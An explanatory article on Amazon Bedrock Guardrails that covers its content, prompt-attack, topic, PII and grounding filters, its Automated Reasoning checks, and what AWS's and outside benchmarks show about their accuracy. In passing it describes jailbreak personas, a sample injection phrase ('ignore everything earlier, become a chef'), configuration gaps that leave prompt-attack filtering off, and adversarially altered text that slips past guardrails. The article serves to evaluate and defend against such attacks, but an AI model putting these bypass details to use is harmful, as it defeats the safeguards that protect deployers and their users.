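# Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: how its filters and Automated Reasoning checks work, and how well

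## What is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and how do its filters work?

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a set of checks that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells to companies building generative AI applications. The checks run on what users send to a foundation model and on what the model sends back. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Amazon's Nova, that companies build applications on. Customers access these models through Bedrock, an AWS service that the trade publication CIO Dive describes as a hub where organizations deploy and fine-tune them. A customer chooses which checks to run and how strict to make them, and AWS calls the resulting configuration a guardrail. The guardrail runs outside the model, so a company can use it with several models or keep it when switching models.

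AWS acknowledged in *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (November 28, 2023) that many foundation models have built-in protections, but argued that customers would still want controls fitted to their own business. Its example was a bank that wants its online assistant to avoid investment advice. A general-purpose model has no reason to refuse a harmless question such as whether bonds are safer than shares, but a bank does, because it may be held responsible for the answer.

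The 2023 preview offered only denied topics and content filters, and only in English. AWS's blog post *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases* described redaction of personal data as "in the works". The general release on April 23, 2024 added it, along with word filters and a filter for prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024). In July 2024 AWS added contextual grounding checks, which score an answer against a source document, and a way to use guardrails with models hosted anywhere. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* dates image filters to December 2024, a choice of two service tiers to June 2025, and the sixth safeguard, Automated Reasoning checks, to August 5, 2025. These checks translate an answer into logic and test it against a company's written rules, whereas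 the five older safeguards rely on estimates or string matching.

### One request, start to finish

When a customer asks a bank's online assistant about account fees, a guardrail attached to the assistant's model first evaluates the question. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, it runs all the configured checks in parallel to save time. If any check blocks the question, the customer gets a message the bank wrote in advance, and AWS discards the model call. The bank then pays only for the evaluation, not for the model.

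If the input passes every check, the model writes its answer and the guardrail checks that too. If the answer passes, the customer receives it unchanged. If a check finds a problem, the guardrail either replaces the whole answer with the bank's stock message or masks the sensitive personal data and lets the rest through, depending on the settings. Because the model has already run, the bank pays for the model call even though the customer never sees the original answer.

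Most checks also have a detect-only setting, in which the guardrail reports what it found but lets the text pass. A company could run a new check this way for a few weeks to see what it would have blocked. Text that is blocked from reaching the bank's customer may still appear in the bank's own records. AWS tells Bedrock users to turn off invocation logs if they don't want blocked content to appear there as plain text.

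### Content filters and prompt attacks

Content filters look for harmful material in six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (which includes criminal activity) and prompt attacks. For each category, a classifier rates its confidence that the text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The customer sets each category's filter strength on the same scale. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a low-strength filter blocks only text rated harmful with high confidence. Medium strength also blocks medium-confidence text, and high strength blocks low-confidence text as well.

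One statement can score in several categories at once. AWS gives the example of a sentence rated high for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content. With every filter at medium strength, either the hate score or the violence score would be enough to block it, but the insult score would not. The levels measure how likely a sentence is to belong to a category, not how severe it is. Filters at low strength could therefore block a mild but unmistakable insult and let a veiled threat through.

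Prompt attacks need a separate mechanism. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* distinguishes three types. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the model's safety training, often by giving the model a persona that supposedly has no restrictions. Prompt injection is an attempt to override the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might tell the banking assistant to ignore everything earlier, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. Prompt leakage is an attempt to make the model reveal the developer's instructions.

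A developer's legitimate instructions can look much like a prompt attack. A bank's instruction "You are a banking assistant" has the same form as a user's "You are a chemistry expert", so a filter that checks the whole prompt can't distinguish them. The developer therefore wraps the user's words in tags, and the filter checks only the tagged text. AWS says customers must always use the tags with InvokeModel, one of the operations that send a prompt to a Bedrock model, because the guardrail doesn't filter prompt attacks without them. If a bank's developer omits the tags, this filter provides no protection even when it is set to high.

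### Topics, words and personal data

The bank can use denied topics to block investment advice. It gives each topic a name, a plain-language definition and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. One guardrail can hold up to 30 topics. The sample definition in AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations about the management or allocation of funds" to earn returns. The guardrail checks whether a prompt or response is about that topic, whatever its wording.

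AWS warns customers against writing a topic definition as an instruction to a chatbot. It also rules out using topics to catch particular names, and it rules out exceptions, such as a topic covering all content except medical information. A bank therefore cannot write a definition that forbids investment advice unless it concerns the bank's own savings accounts. It has to describe exactly what it wants to forbid in positive terms, and test whether questions about savings accounts still get through.

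Names belong in the word filters, which work by exact match, as AWS explains in *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The filters include a ready-made list of profanities, and customers can add up to 10,000 entries of no more than three words each. Exact matching makes the filters predictable, but it also means that misspelling a word gets around them.

Guardrails detects personal data with both a machine-learning model and pattern matching. The model finds built-in types of personally identifiable information (PII), such as physical addresses. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes it as probabilistic and dependent on context. For identifiers specific to one company, the customer can write a regular expression, a formal pattern such as "two letters followed by eight digits", and the filter looks for text that matches.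 In either case, the guardrail can block the text or mask only the data it found. Masking is useful when the rest of the text is still needed. For example, AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, suggests using it to remove callers' details from summaries of call center conversations.

### Contextual grounding checks

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that their sources do not support. Companies often try to prevent this by retrieving relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. The contextual grounding check then gives the model's answer a grounding score, which estimates whether those documents support it, and a relevance score, which estimates whether it addresses the question. The customer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and the guardrail blocks any answer that falls below either minimum.

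AWS demonstrated this in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), using five lines about bank fees as the source, a grounding threshold of 0.85 and a relevance threshold of 0.5. The model correctly answered a question about the fees on a checking account, and the answer passed. The next question was about the transaction charge on a credit card. For credit cards, the source mentions only a 23.99% charge for late payment, so the model's answer was relevant but unsupported, and the guardrail blocked it for a low grounding score. The answer to a question about transaction charges on a checking account failed on relevance instead, because the model gave the monthly fee, which is in the source but doesn't answer the question.

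The check measures how faithfully a response follows a source document. If the bank's fee schedule is out of date, an answer that repeats it faithfully will score well and be wrong. The relevance score is also lenient. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the guardrail processes a response in chunks, and one relevant chunk makes the whole response count as relevant. The source is limited to 100,000 characters, the question to 1,000 and the response to 5,000.

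A bank that adds grounding checks carelessly could also weaken the filters it already has. The developer has to label which text is the source and which is the question, and AWS notes that text with only those labels is exempt from every other safeguard, including prompt-attack detection. The developer must add a further label for the other safeguards to examine that text. This matters because retrieved documents are an obvious place for an attacker to hide instructions to the model, and the question is the user's own input.

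### Tiers and automatic updates

Content filters, denied topics and grounding checks each come in two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic covers English, French and Spanish. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), Standard covers up to 60 languages and handles typographical errors better. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* also lists prompt leakage detection and checks for harmful content in code comments and variable names as exclusive to Standard, which allows topic definitions of up to 1,000 characters, compared with 200 for Classic.

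The Classic and Standard tiers use different criteria for grounding checks. Classic lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard accepts both. The same answer can therefore get a different score on each tier, and AWS advises customers who switch to retest their thresholds on their own data. Classic is the default, and updating a guardrail without specifying the tier returns the grounding check to Classic.

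To use the Standard tier, the customer must agree to cross-Region inference, which lets AWS process requests in a different geographical Region from the one the customer chose. A company with strict rules about where its data goes may be unable to use this tier.

AWS periodically updates the models behind the safeguards and applies the updates automatically, so a guardrail can change even if its owner doesn't edit it. AWS recommends that customers keep testing. Any test result for these filters may no longer apply after an update.

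### Ways to call the checks

In the simplest arrangement, as in the banking example, the developer names a guardrail in the request to a Bedrock model, and AWS runs the checks before and after the model responds. This relies on every team remembering to name the guardrail. Since April 2026, a central security team can impose safeguards on all Bedrock model calls across an organization's accounts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026).

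ApplyGuardrail, an interface that AWS added in July 2024, lets an application run a guardrail's checks without calling a foundation model. The application sends a piece of text, labels it as input or output, and receives the guardrail's decision. The interface therefore also works with models that run outside Bedrock, and AWS gives Google's Gemini as an example. In a demonstration, AWS defined personal financial advice as a topic to block and submitted a question about how to invest for a retirement income of $5,000 a month, and the guardrail returned a prewritten apology. Developers can also choose when to run the checks. For example, an application can check a question before searching its documents, then check the answer after the model writes it.

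This design is hard to use with agents, which are applications in which the model plans a task, calls tools such as a database or a payment system, reads the results and repeats, sometimes for dozens of steps. Each step carries its own risks, and a company would need many separate guardrails to cover them all. AWS responded on June 16, 2026 with a third interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The developer lists the checks to run in each request instead of creating a guardrail in advance, and can place the request wherever it is useful, for example just before the agent uses a tool or just after the tool returns its result.

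InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores between 0 and 1 and leaves any blocking or masking to the application's own code, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. A bank might stop a money transfer when the injection score passes 0.5 but only log the same score on a question about opening hours. This is flexible, but the bank has to choose the thresholds and write the code that applies them. The API also offers fewer checks. It includes content filters, prompt-attack detection and personal data, but not denied topics, word filters, grounding or Automated Reasoning checks.

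A day later, AWS made guardrails available in AgentCore, its platform for running agents (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). This gave companies another option if they would rather have AWS do the enforcing. The guardrails can evaluate what goes into each tool call and what comes out of each authorized action.

### Checks that read the whole conversation

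A check that sees one message at a time can miss an attack spread over several turns, each harmless by itself. It can just as easily mistake a harmless message for an attack. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to ignore the generated files, which is an ordinary instruction but resembles the start of a prompt injection.

On November 29, 2026, AWS previewed stateful guardrails, which take the earlier conversation into account. According to a summary by the news site AiSeek, *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the application supplies its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the earlier turns, and the service selects the parts relevant to the message being checked. The preview adds two checks to InvokeGuardrailChecks. The first is meant to catch prompt attacks that unfold over several turns or hide in tool results, without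 flagging orders like the programmer's. The second examines prompts and the agent's tool calls for security threats: connections to internet addresses that AWS has identified as malicious, commands that could expose passwords or raise the agent's privileges, and calls that break a security principle given the session so far. If this second check runs before the tool does, the application can stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or only log it.

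Only approved customers in two US Regions can use the preview, and AiSeek reports that the announcement included no performance figures. The reasoning behind it is sound, since some attacks can't be detected from any single message. It is unknown how many more of these attacks the new checks catch, or how many ordinary orders they let through.

### Precision, recall and the two meanings of "false positive"

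To see how to judge any of these filters, suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. If the filter flags 120 messages and 80 of those are harmful, it has missed 20 harmful messages and flagged 40 harmless ones.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that were actually harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), which is about 73%. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of two numbers, so a filter can't get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the most blatant message.

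Precision depends heavily on the share of messages that are harmful. If the same filter, with the same error rates, screens 1,000 messages of which only 10 are harmful, it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 44 of the 990 harmless ones, so precision drops to roughly 15%. Most messages to a real bank are harmless questions about things like fees, so a test set with many attacks will overstate the filter's precision in real use.

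The 40 harmless messages that the filter flagged in the first example are false positives. Each is a *wrong block*, in which a customer with a reasonable question gets a canned apology. In AWS's own paper on Automated Reasoning checks, the term means nearly the opposite. Those checks look for correct answers, so a "positive" is a finding of Valid, and a false positive is a *wrong approval*, in which the bank's system certifies a false answer and the customer receives it. Recall also has a different meaning in that paper, where it is the share of correct answers that the checks find Valid.

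## How do Automated Reasoning checks work, and what does "99%" mean?

Automated Reasoning checks are for questions that an organization's written rules already answer. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant whether they qualify for a mortgage with a given down payment. AWS previewed the checks in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), using the example of a human-resources policy with rules about employees' tenure, location and performance.

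*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues on the team that built the checks, gives the fullest description of them. First, once for each policy, language models translate the document into a policy model made up of typed variables and logical rules. Then, for every answer, language models translate the answer into the same variables, and an SMT solver tests it against the rules. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together.

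### From a document to a policy model

Language models reason less reliably over long texts, so the system splits the document into short passages. For each passage, a model finds the statements that express rules, declares the variables they need and writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. If the result contains an error, the system sends it back to the model to fix. The system then combines the results from all the passages, merging variables that appear to mean the same thing and dropping duplicate rules. A 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

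AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the sample rule `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`, which means that a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. Each variable also has a plain-language description, which AWS calls the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of `tenureMonths` is "How long the employee has worked", a model may fail to turn "two years" into 24.

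People can then inspect, test and repair the policy model. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. For reviewers who don't read SMT-LIB, the system translates the rules into English using fixed templates, which avoids the errors a language model could introduce. A fidelity report links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how completely and accurately the rules capture the document.

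Vetting is optional, and reviewers can use two kinds of test. A reviewer can write a question and answer with the expected result, which tests both the rules and the translation. The system can also generate a scenario for the reviewer to judge as possible or impossible. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates this with a mortgage policy. The solver derives these scenarios directly from the rules, so if one is absurd, the rules are wrong. In November 2025, AWS also began generating test questions and answers from the source document, as it announced in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).

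### From an answer to a finding

Three language models each translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion, which is what the answer claims about the case. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes a premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and a conclusion that the park allows entry.

The solver counts any two of the three translations as agreeing if their formulas are logically equivalent, even if they look different. A claim's confidence score is the share of translations that support it. If two translations support the claim that the visitor may enter and the third supports the opposite claim, the claims score 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. By default, the system requires a score of 3/3, but customers can lower this threshold.

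For a claim that meets the threshold, the solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case can exist, the conclusion follows. The system returns one of seven findings for each claim:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too large or complicated to process |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the models agree on a translation |
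| NoTranslations | The models cannot express the text in the policy model's variables |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict one another |
| Invalid | The rules and premises prove the conclusion false |
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the conclusion true |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion fits the rules and premises but does not follow from them |

The system must rule out Impossible before it can return Valid, because any conclusion follows from contradictory statements. With a Valid or Invalid finding, it also returns the rules that determined the result, so an auditor can check the proof. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks support only US English and report findings without blocking anything, so the bank's own code must decide what to do.

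### The park example

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission policy. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of their admission with credits, which are worth $1 each, cost 60 cents and come in batches of five. Visitors who use credits can get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% federal tax applies to the final expense.

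A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The sums come out differently with and without credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($23.125 in cash, $9 on credits) |
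| Spending with 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the visitor gets in with six cents to spare, even though the discount is smaller. The premises (a senior, low season, $35.40) are compatible with both outcomes, so the finding is Satisfiable. The solver supplies one scenario for each outcome. The chatbot could use these scenarios to give a better answer, that $35.40 is enough only for a visitor who buys credits.

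An and colleagues asked two Claude models from 2025 the same question, and both judged the chatbot's answer valid. One, Opus 4.1, considered the credits but dismissed them because they lower the discount, without working out the total.

### The advertised 99%

AWS made the checks generally available in August 2025, promising "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the claim on June 16 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), and the figure also appears on its product page. Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president who co-wrote the paper, repeated it in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026). None of these pages cites a published test for the figure or explains what "up to" covers.

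The first version of the paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) under the same title, appeared on November 12, 2025, three months after the advertisement. Its abstract reports more than 99% *soundness*, the closest published match to the advertised figure, but soundness and accuracy are different measures.

In the current version, the main test uses 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents, 377 of them correct and 186 not. An and colleagues ran each pair three times, because language models vary from run to run, and got 1,689 decisions. Nobody had vetted the policy models. The results were:

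| | Checks returned Valid | Checks returned anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that were not valid (558) | 10 | 548 |

All four headline figures follow from these counts:

- **Soundness** is one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions: 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.
- **Precision** is 169 right approvals out of 179, or 94.4%.
- **Recall** is 169 approvals out of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%.
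- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that were right: (169 + 548)/1,689, or about 42.4%.

Soundness is high largely because the checks approved so little. They withheld approval in 89% of decisions, and withholding approval can never lower soundness. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on soundness, with a recall of zero. A checker that approved everything would score 67% on both soundness and accuracy, beating AWS's system on accuracy, the measure used in the advertisements. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention and needs to be considered alongside recall.

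They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of interactions a day and want to know how often a request will get a wrong approval. That is sensible to measure, but someone who has just received an approved answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is precision. In this test, about one approval in 18 was wrong. Precision would be higher for a chatbot that is usually right. If 90% of its answers were correct and the checks kept the same error rates, about 98.7% of approvals would be right.

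Those error rates may not carry over to a real chatbot, however. The team created most of the test's incorrect answers by mechanically altering correct ones, either removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. An and colleagues admit that these may not resemble the mistakes language models make. The altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. The sample of errors is also small. The team tested each pair three times, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four pairs.

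### Judges and other logic systems

An and colleagues ran the same pairs through other methods. The most obvious alternative is a language-model judge, which reads the policy document and judges the answer directly, without a solver. They also tested LINC, an earlier research system that translates both the document and the answer into logic anew for every question.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
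|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges that must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

With a single translation, the checks perform almost exactly like the panel of three judges. Much of the advantage in soundness therefore seems to come from requiring three translations to agree. This requirement removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones, nearly nine for each wrong approval removed.

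The single judge with extended thinking approved almost four times as many correct answers as AWS's full system, but also about five times as many wrong ones. The share of its approvals that were correct was only slightly lower (92.7% against 94.4%). A bank that wants the fewest wrong approvals would still prefer AWS's system, and a judge cannot offer a proof that an auditor can check. The single judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and newer models may do better as judges and as translators.

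LINC made only one wrong approval, so it would rank first on soundness alone. But it gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with five for AWS's system.

### AWS's reply, and the airline study

An and colleagues defend low recall as "more deferrals, not more failures", because wrongly approving an answer does more harm than withholding approval from a correct one. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for 0% interest, the harm is real and can be repeated across many customers. If the checks withhold approval from a correct answer, the application can have the model revise it or pass the question to an employee. This argument is reasonable for a mortgage decision if the bank has a way to handle the deferrals. At the recall measured here, 85% of correct answers would need another step.

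The second part of the reply is that people can improve the policy model. The team built one model of Ryanair's refund policy automatically and had a person spend several hours refining another. They tested both on 62 cases, drawn from the policy's statements and from questions and answers, some written by a language model and some by three people. The refined model had a recall of 45.5% (20 of 44 correct answers), up from 25% (11 of 44). It made no wrong approvals, down from two, which raised soundness from 96.8% to 100%.

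In one case, a reviewer repaired two refund rules that conflicted after automatic translation. The policy first says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation had made both rules unconditional, so a correct answer about denied boarding came back as Impossible, along with the two conflicting rules. Fixing other problems required deciding what the airline meant. For example, the policy says passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether that includes those who flew anyway.

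Vetting evidently helps, but the study is too small to establish the 100% figure. The team held out only about a third of the cases, so the reviewer may have refined the rules against some of the others. Only 18 of the cases were not valid, and a system that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18. Before vetting, soundness on this real policy was below the team's target of 99%.

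### What the solver proves, and what it can't

A Valid finding proves that the conclusion follows from the formal rules and premises, but not that the rules match the policy document or that the premises and conclusion match what the customer and the chatbot said. AWS itself says that the result is correct if the translation is correct.

The park example depends on such a translation. The policy applies the 10% tax to "the final expense", which the paper takes to mean the $32.125 that the visitor spends. It could also mean the $38.125 admission fee. The tax would then be $3.81 and the total with credits $35.94, so the senior couldn't afford to enter with or without credits, and "not enough" would be Valid. The solver would prove either result equally rigorously, but it can't determine which meaning the park intended.

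The parental-leave rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible, but it doesn't make anyone else ineligible. If a chatbot told someone with three months' service that they qualified, the finding would be Satisfiable with only that rule in the policy model, although most people would call the answer wrong. The model needs a second rule that makes everyone else ineligible. The paper lists implicit assumptions like this among its limitations, along with numerical tables, cross-references, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits.

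The translation can also leave things out. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may return Valid. The finding will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the application has to check the finding for untranslated content.

In Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, Cook imagines an employee who spends "20% of my time at work" asking about a benefit that requires a contract for at least 20% of full-time hours. The phrase may or may not describe the contract. Comparing several models' translations can expose this ambiguity, and the application can then ask the employee what they meant. But if all the models make the same mistake, the comparison misses it and the confidence score is still 1.0.

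Research from 2026 supports this concern, though none of it tested the Bedrock product. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), who work at AWS, studied security requirements such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", which a model might translate as demanding any valid credential or something much stricter. They grouped equivalent translations and chose the formula from the largest group. In five of the 20 cases that experts judged, that formula was unsafe. Bedrock also relies on agreement between translations, but its default is stricter because it requires all of them to agree.

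*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly et al., 2026) examines translations that run without error and produce the expected verdict but have the wrong meaning, for example because "less than" has replaced "greater than". It scores detection methods by how often they rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, where 0.5 is chance. A vote among five translations scored 0.863, and a model trained for the task scored 0.961. Four of the paper's authors also worked on AWS's paper, so the study is partly the AWS team's own search for a better safeguard.

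Another possible safeguard is to translate the formula back into English, formalize it again and check whether the two formulas match. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on Texas statutes. Rules that failed the comparison had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed. However, a back-translation check scored only 0.578 on Singh and colleagues' harder examples.

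The most independent evidence comes from *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which tested five language models by having them translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logical formulas for a solver to check. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%, and the paper identified translation as the main bottleneck. The solver often found that a conclusion didn't follow because the formulas lacked an assumption that a lawyer would take for granted. Yet for all five models, this method accepted unsupported conclusions less often than asking the model directly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, such errors fell from 20.3% of cases to 3.9%. AWS describes the same tradeoff, fewer wrong approvals in exchange for more refusals, but this test used data that AWS didn't choose. Some of the difficulty lies in the language itself, since two trained annotators applying strict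 logical definitions to these clauses agreed on only 81% of them.

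## How well do the filters perform in outside tests?

AWS's paper on Automated Reasoning checks gives enough detail for readers to recompute its results. For the content filters and grounding checks, AWS advertises percentages without citing a published test:

| Advertised figure | Percentage of what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 85% more harmful content blocked | Unclear | The model's built-in protections |
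| Up to 88% of harmful multimodal content blocked | Harmful text and images | Nothing |
| Over 75% of hallucinated responses filtered | Unsupported answers when a model works from documents | Nothing |
| Standard tier: recall over 78% | Harmful items in the 14 most common languages | Nothing |
| Standard tier: recall up by over 15% for harmful content, 30% for prompt attacks and 32% for denied topics | Items the filter should flag | Classic tier |
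| Standard tier: recall 33–49% better across languages | Items the filter should flag | Unnamed competitors |

AWS has presented its 85% figure in two ways. In 2024 it advertised blocking "as much as 85% more harmful content" on top of models' own protections. Taken literally, that is possible only if the model alone blocks no more than 54% of harmful content, since otherwise too little is left to block. TechRepublic's *AWS Summit* reported AWS's responsible-AI lead as saying that custom guardrails can remove up to 85% of harmful content.

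AWS's product page presents the 88% figure as the share of harmful content blocked, which is recall and doesn't count harmless content blocked by mistake. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* calls the figure accuracy, which would count those mistakes.

AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives more informative figures for the Standard tier because it includes balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the filter lets through. Across the 14 languages, AWS reports recall of just over 78% and balanced accuracy of just over 88%, which implies that the filter wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless items. That would be a good result, but AWS doesn't name the test set, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the items were.

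### Poly-Guard

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest outside test that includes Bedrock, comparing 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 items. The test is based on over 150 real policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. A language model extracted more than 1,000 rules from these documents, and models with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke each rule. A model then rewrote each example with as few changes as possible to make its purpose harmless, such as raising awareness of a fraud instead of committing it. Half the test is therefore harmless text that closely resembles the harmful half.

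Two members of the team work at Virtue AI, an AI security company that partly funded the research, but none of its products is among the 19 tested. The table shows Bedrock's two best results and two of its worst. For comparison, it also shows IBM's Granite Guardian (the 3B version), which did better than Bedrock, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which did worse. Each cell gives F1, then recall, both out of 100.

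| Domain | Bedrock | Granite Guardian | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 80.2 / 79.7 | 85.0 / 90.0 | 3.3 / 1.8 |
| Finance | 64.1 / 53.0 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Social-media messaging | 39.1 / 27.9 | 71.1 / 81.6 | 20.2 / 12.7 |
| EU AI Act | 28.3 / 27.1 | 67.9 / 79.3 | 2.5 / 1.3 |

In the other areas, which include law, education and computer code, Bedrock's F1 ranged from 43.6 to 56.9. Bedrock missed more than half of the harmful items in every area except cybersecurity and finance.

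F1 may make Bedrock look worse than it is in practice. In a test where half the items are harmful, a filter that flagged everything would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7. That would beat Bedrock everywhere except in cybersecurity, even though the filter would be useless. Similarly, Granite Guardian scored high despite wrongly flagging between 37% and 58% of harmless items on the six social platforms in the test. Bedrock's rates were much lower: 8.0% on Instagram, 8.7% on X, 9.0% on Spotify, 9.3% on YouTube, 13.3% on Reddit and 22.5% on Discord.

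Bedrock also showed the usual tradeoff between missing harmful items and blocking harmless ones. It caught 60.6% of the harmful items on Discord, where it also wrongly flagged harmless items most often, but only 32.5% on Spotify. Because the harmless items were written to resemble harmful ones, Bedrock probably blocked them more often than it would block ordinary questions about a bank's fees.

Bedrock missed some violations because its filters weren't designed to catch them. On Instagram's rules, its F1 was 59.9 for hate speech, which has its own content filter, but 17.9 for misinformation, which doesn't. Kang and colleagues kept each product's default configuration, but a customer could have described misinformation, or many of the practices that the EU AI Act restricts, as denied topics. The low scores show that switching on the filters isn't enough to enforce a whole rulebook, but they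 don't measure how well a carefully configured guardrail would do.

The paper's main adversarial test covers only the five guardrails its authors considered most advanced, which do not include Bedrock. The team took harmful items that all five had caught and altered them to evade detection. The altered versions got past the most robust guardrail 19.8% of the time and the least robust, the 5B version of Granite Guardian, 92.8% of the time. Granite Guardian 5B had done well on unaltered items, so a guardrail that catches ordinary harmful text may still miss text altered to evade it.

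### Tests by rival vendors

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested Bedrock on attacks and harmless prompts in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail included in the comparison. On five sets of attacks, Bedrock's F1 scores ranged from 0.785 to 0.994. It scored higher than Enkrypt's product on two sets and lower on three. Azure's scores ranged from 0.010 to 0.816.

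The results on harmless prompts varied much more. F1 scores are hard to interpret here, so the percentages below are wrong-block rates calculated from them. The calculation assumes that every prompt in a set counts as harmless, as the paper's description suggests. F1 then equals 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of prompts that the guardrail lets through.

| Harmless prompts | Bedrock's F1 | Bedrock's wrong blocks | Enkrypt's wrong blocks |
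|---|---|---|---|
| NoRobots (everyday requests) | 0.978 | 4% | 4% |
| Arena (general user questions) | 0.950 | 10% | 5% |
| PHTest (harmless prompts that look harmful) | 0.938 | 12% | 15% |
| Guardrails AI (harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection) | 0.553 | 62% | 24% |
| Awesome ChatGPT Prompts | 0.112 | 94% | 1% |

The last result is probably due to the kind of prompts in Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection that consists largely of instructions to play a role, such as a travel guide. A prompt-attack filter can easily mistake these for attacks that try to give the model a new persona. With the settings tested here, Bedrock would be nearly unusable for a company whose users write such prompts, but a bank that mostly answers questions about accounts might never notice the problem.

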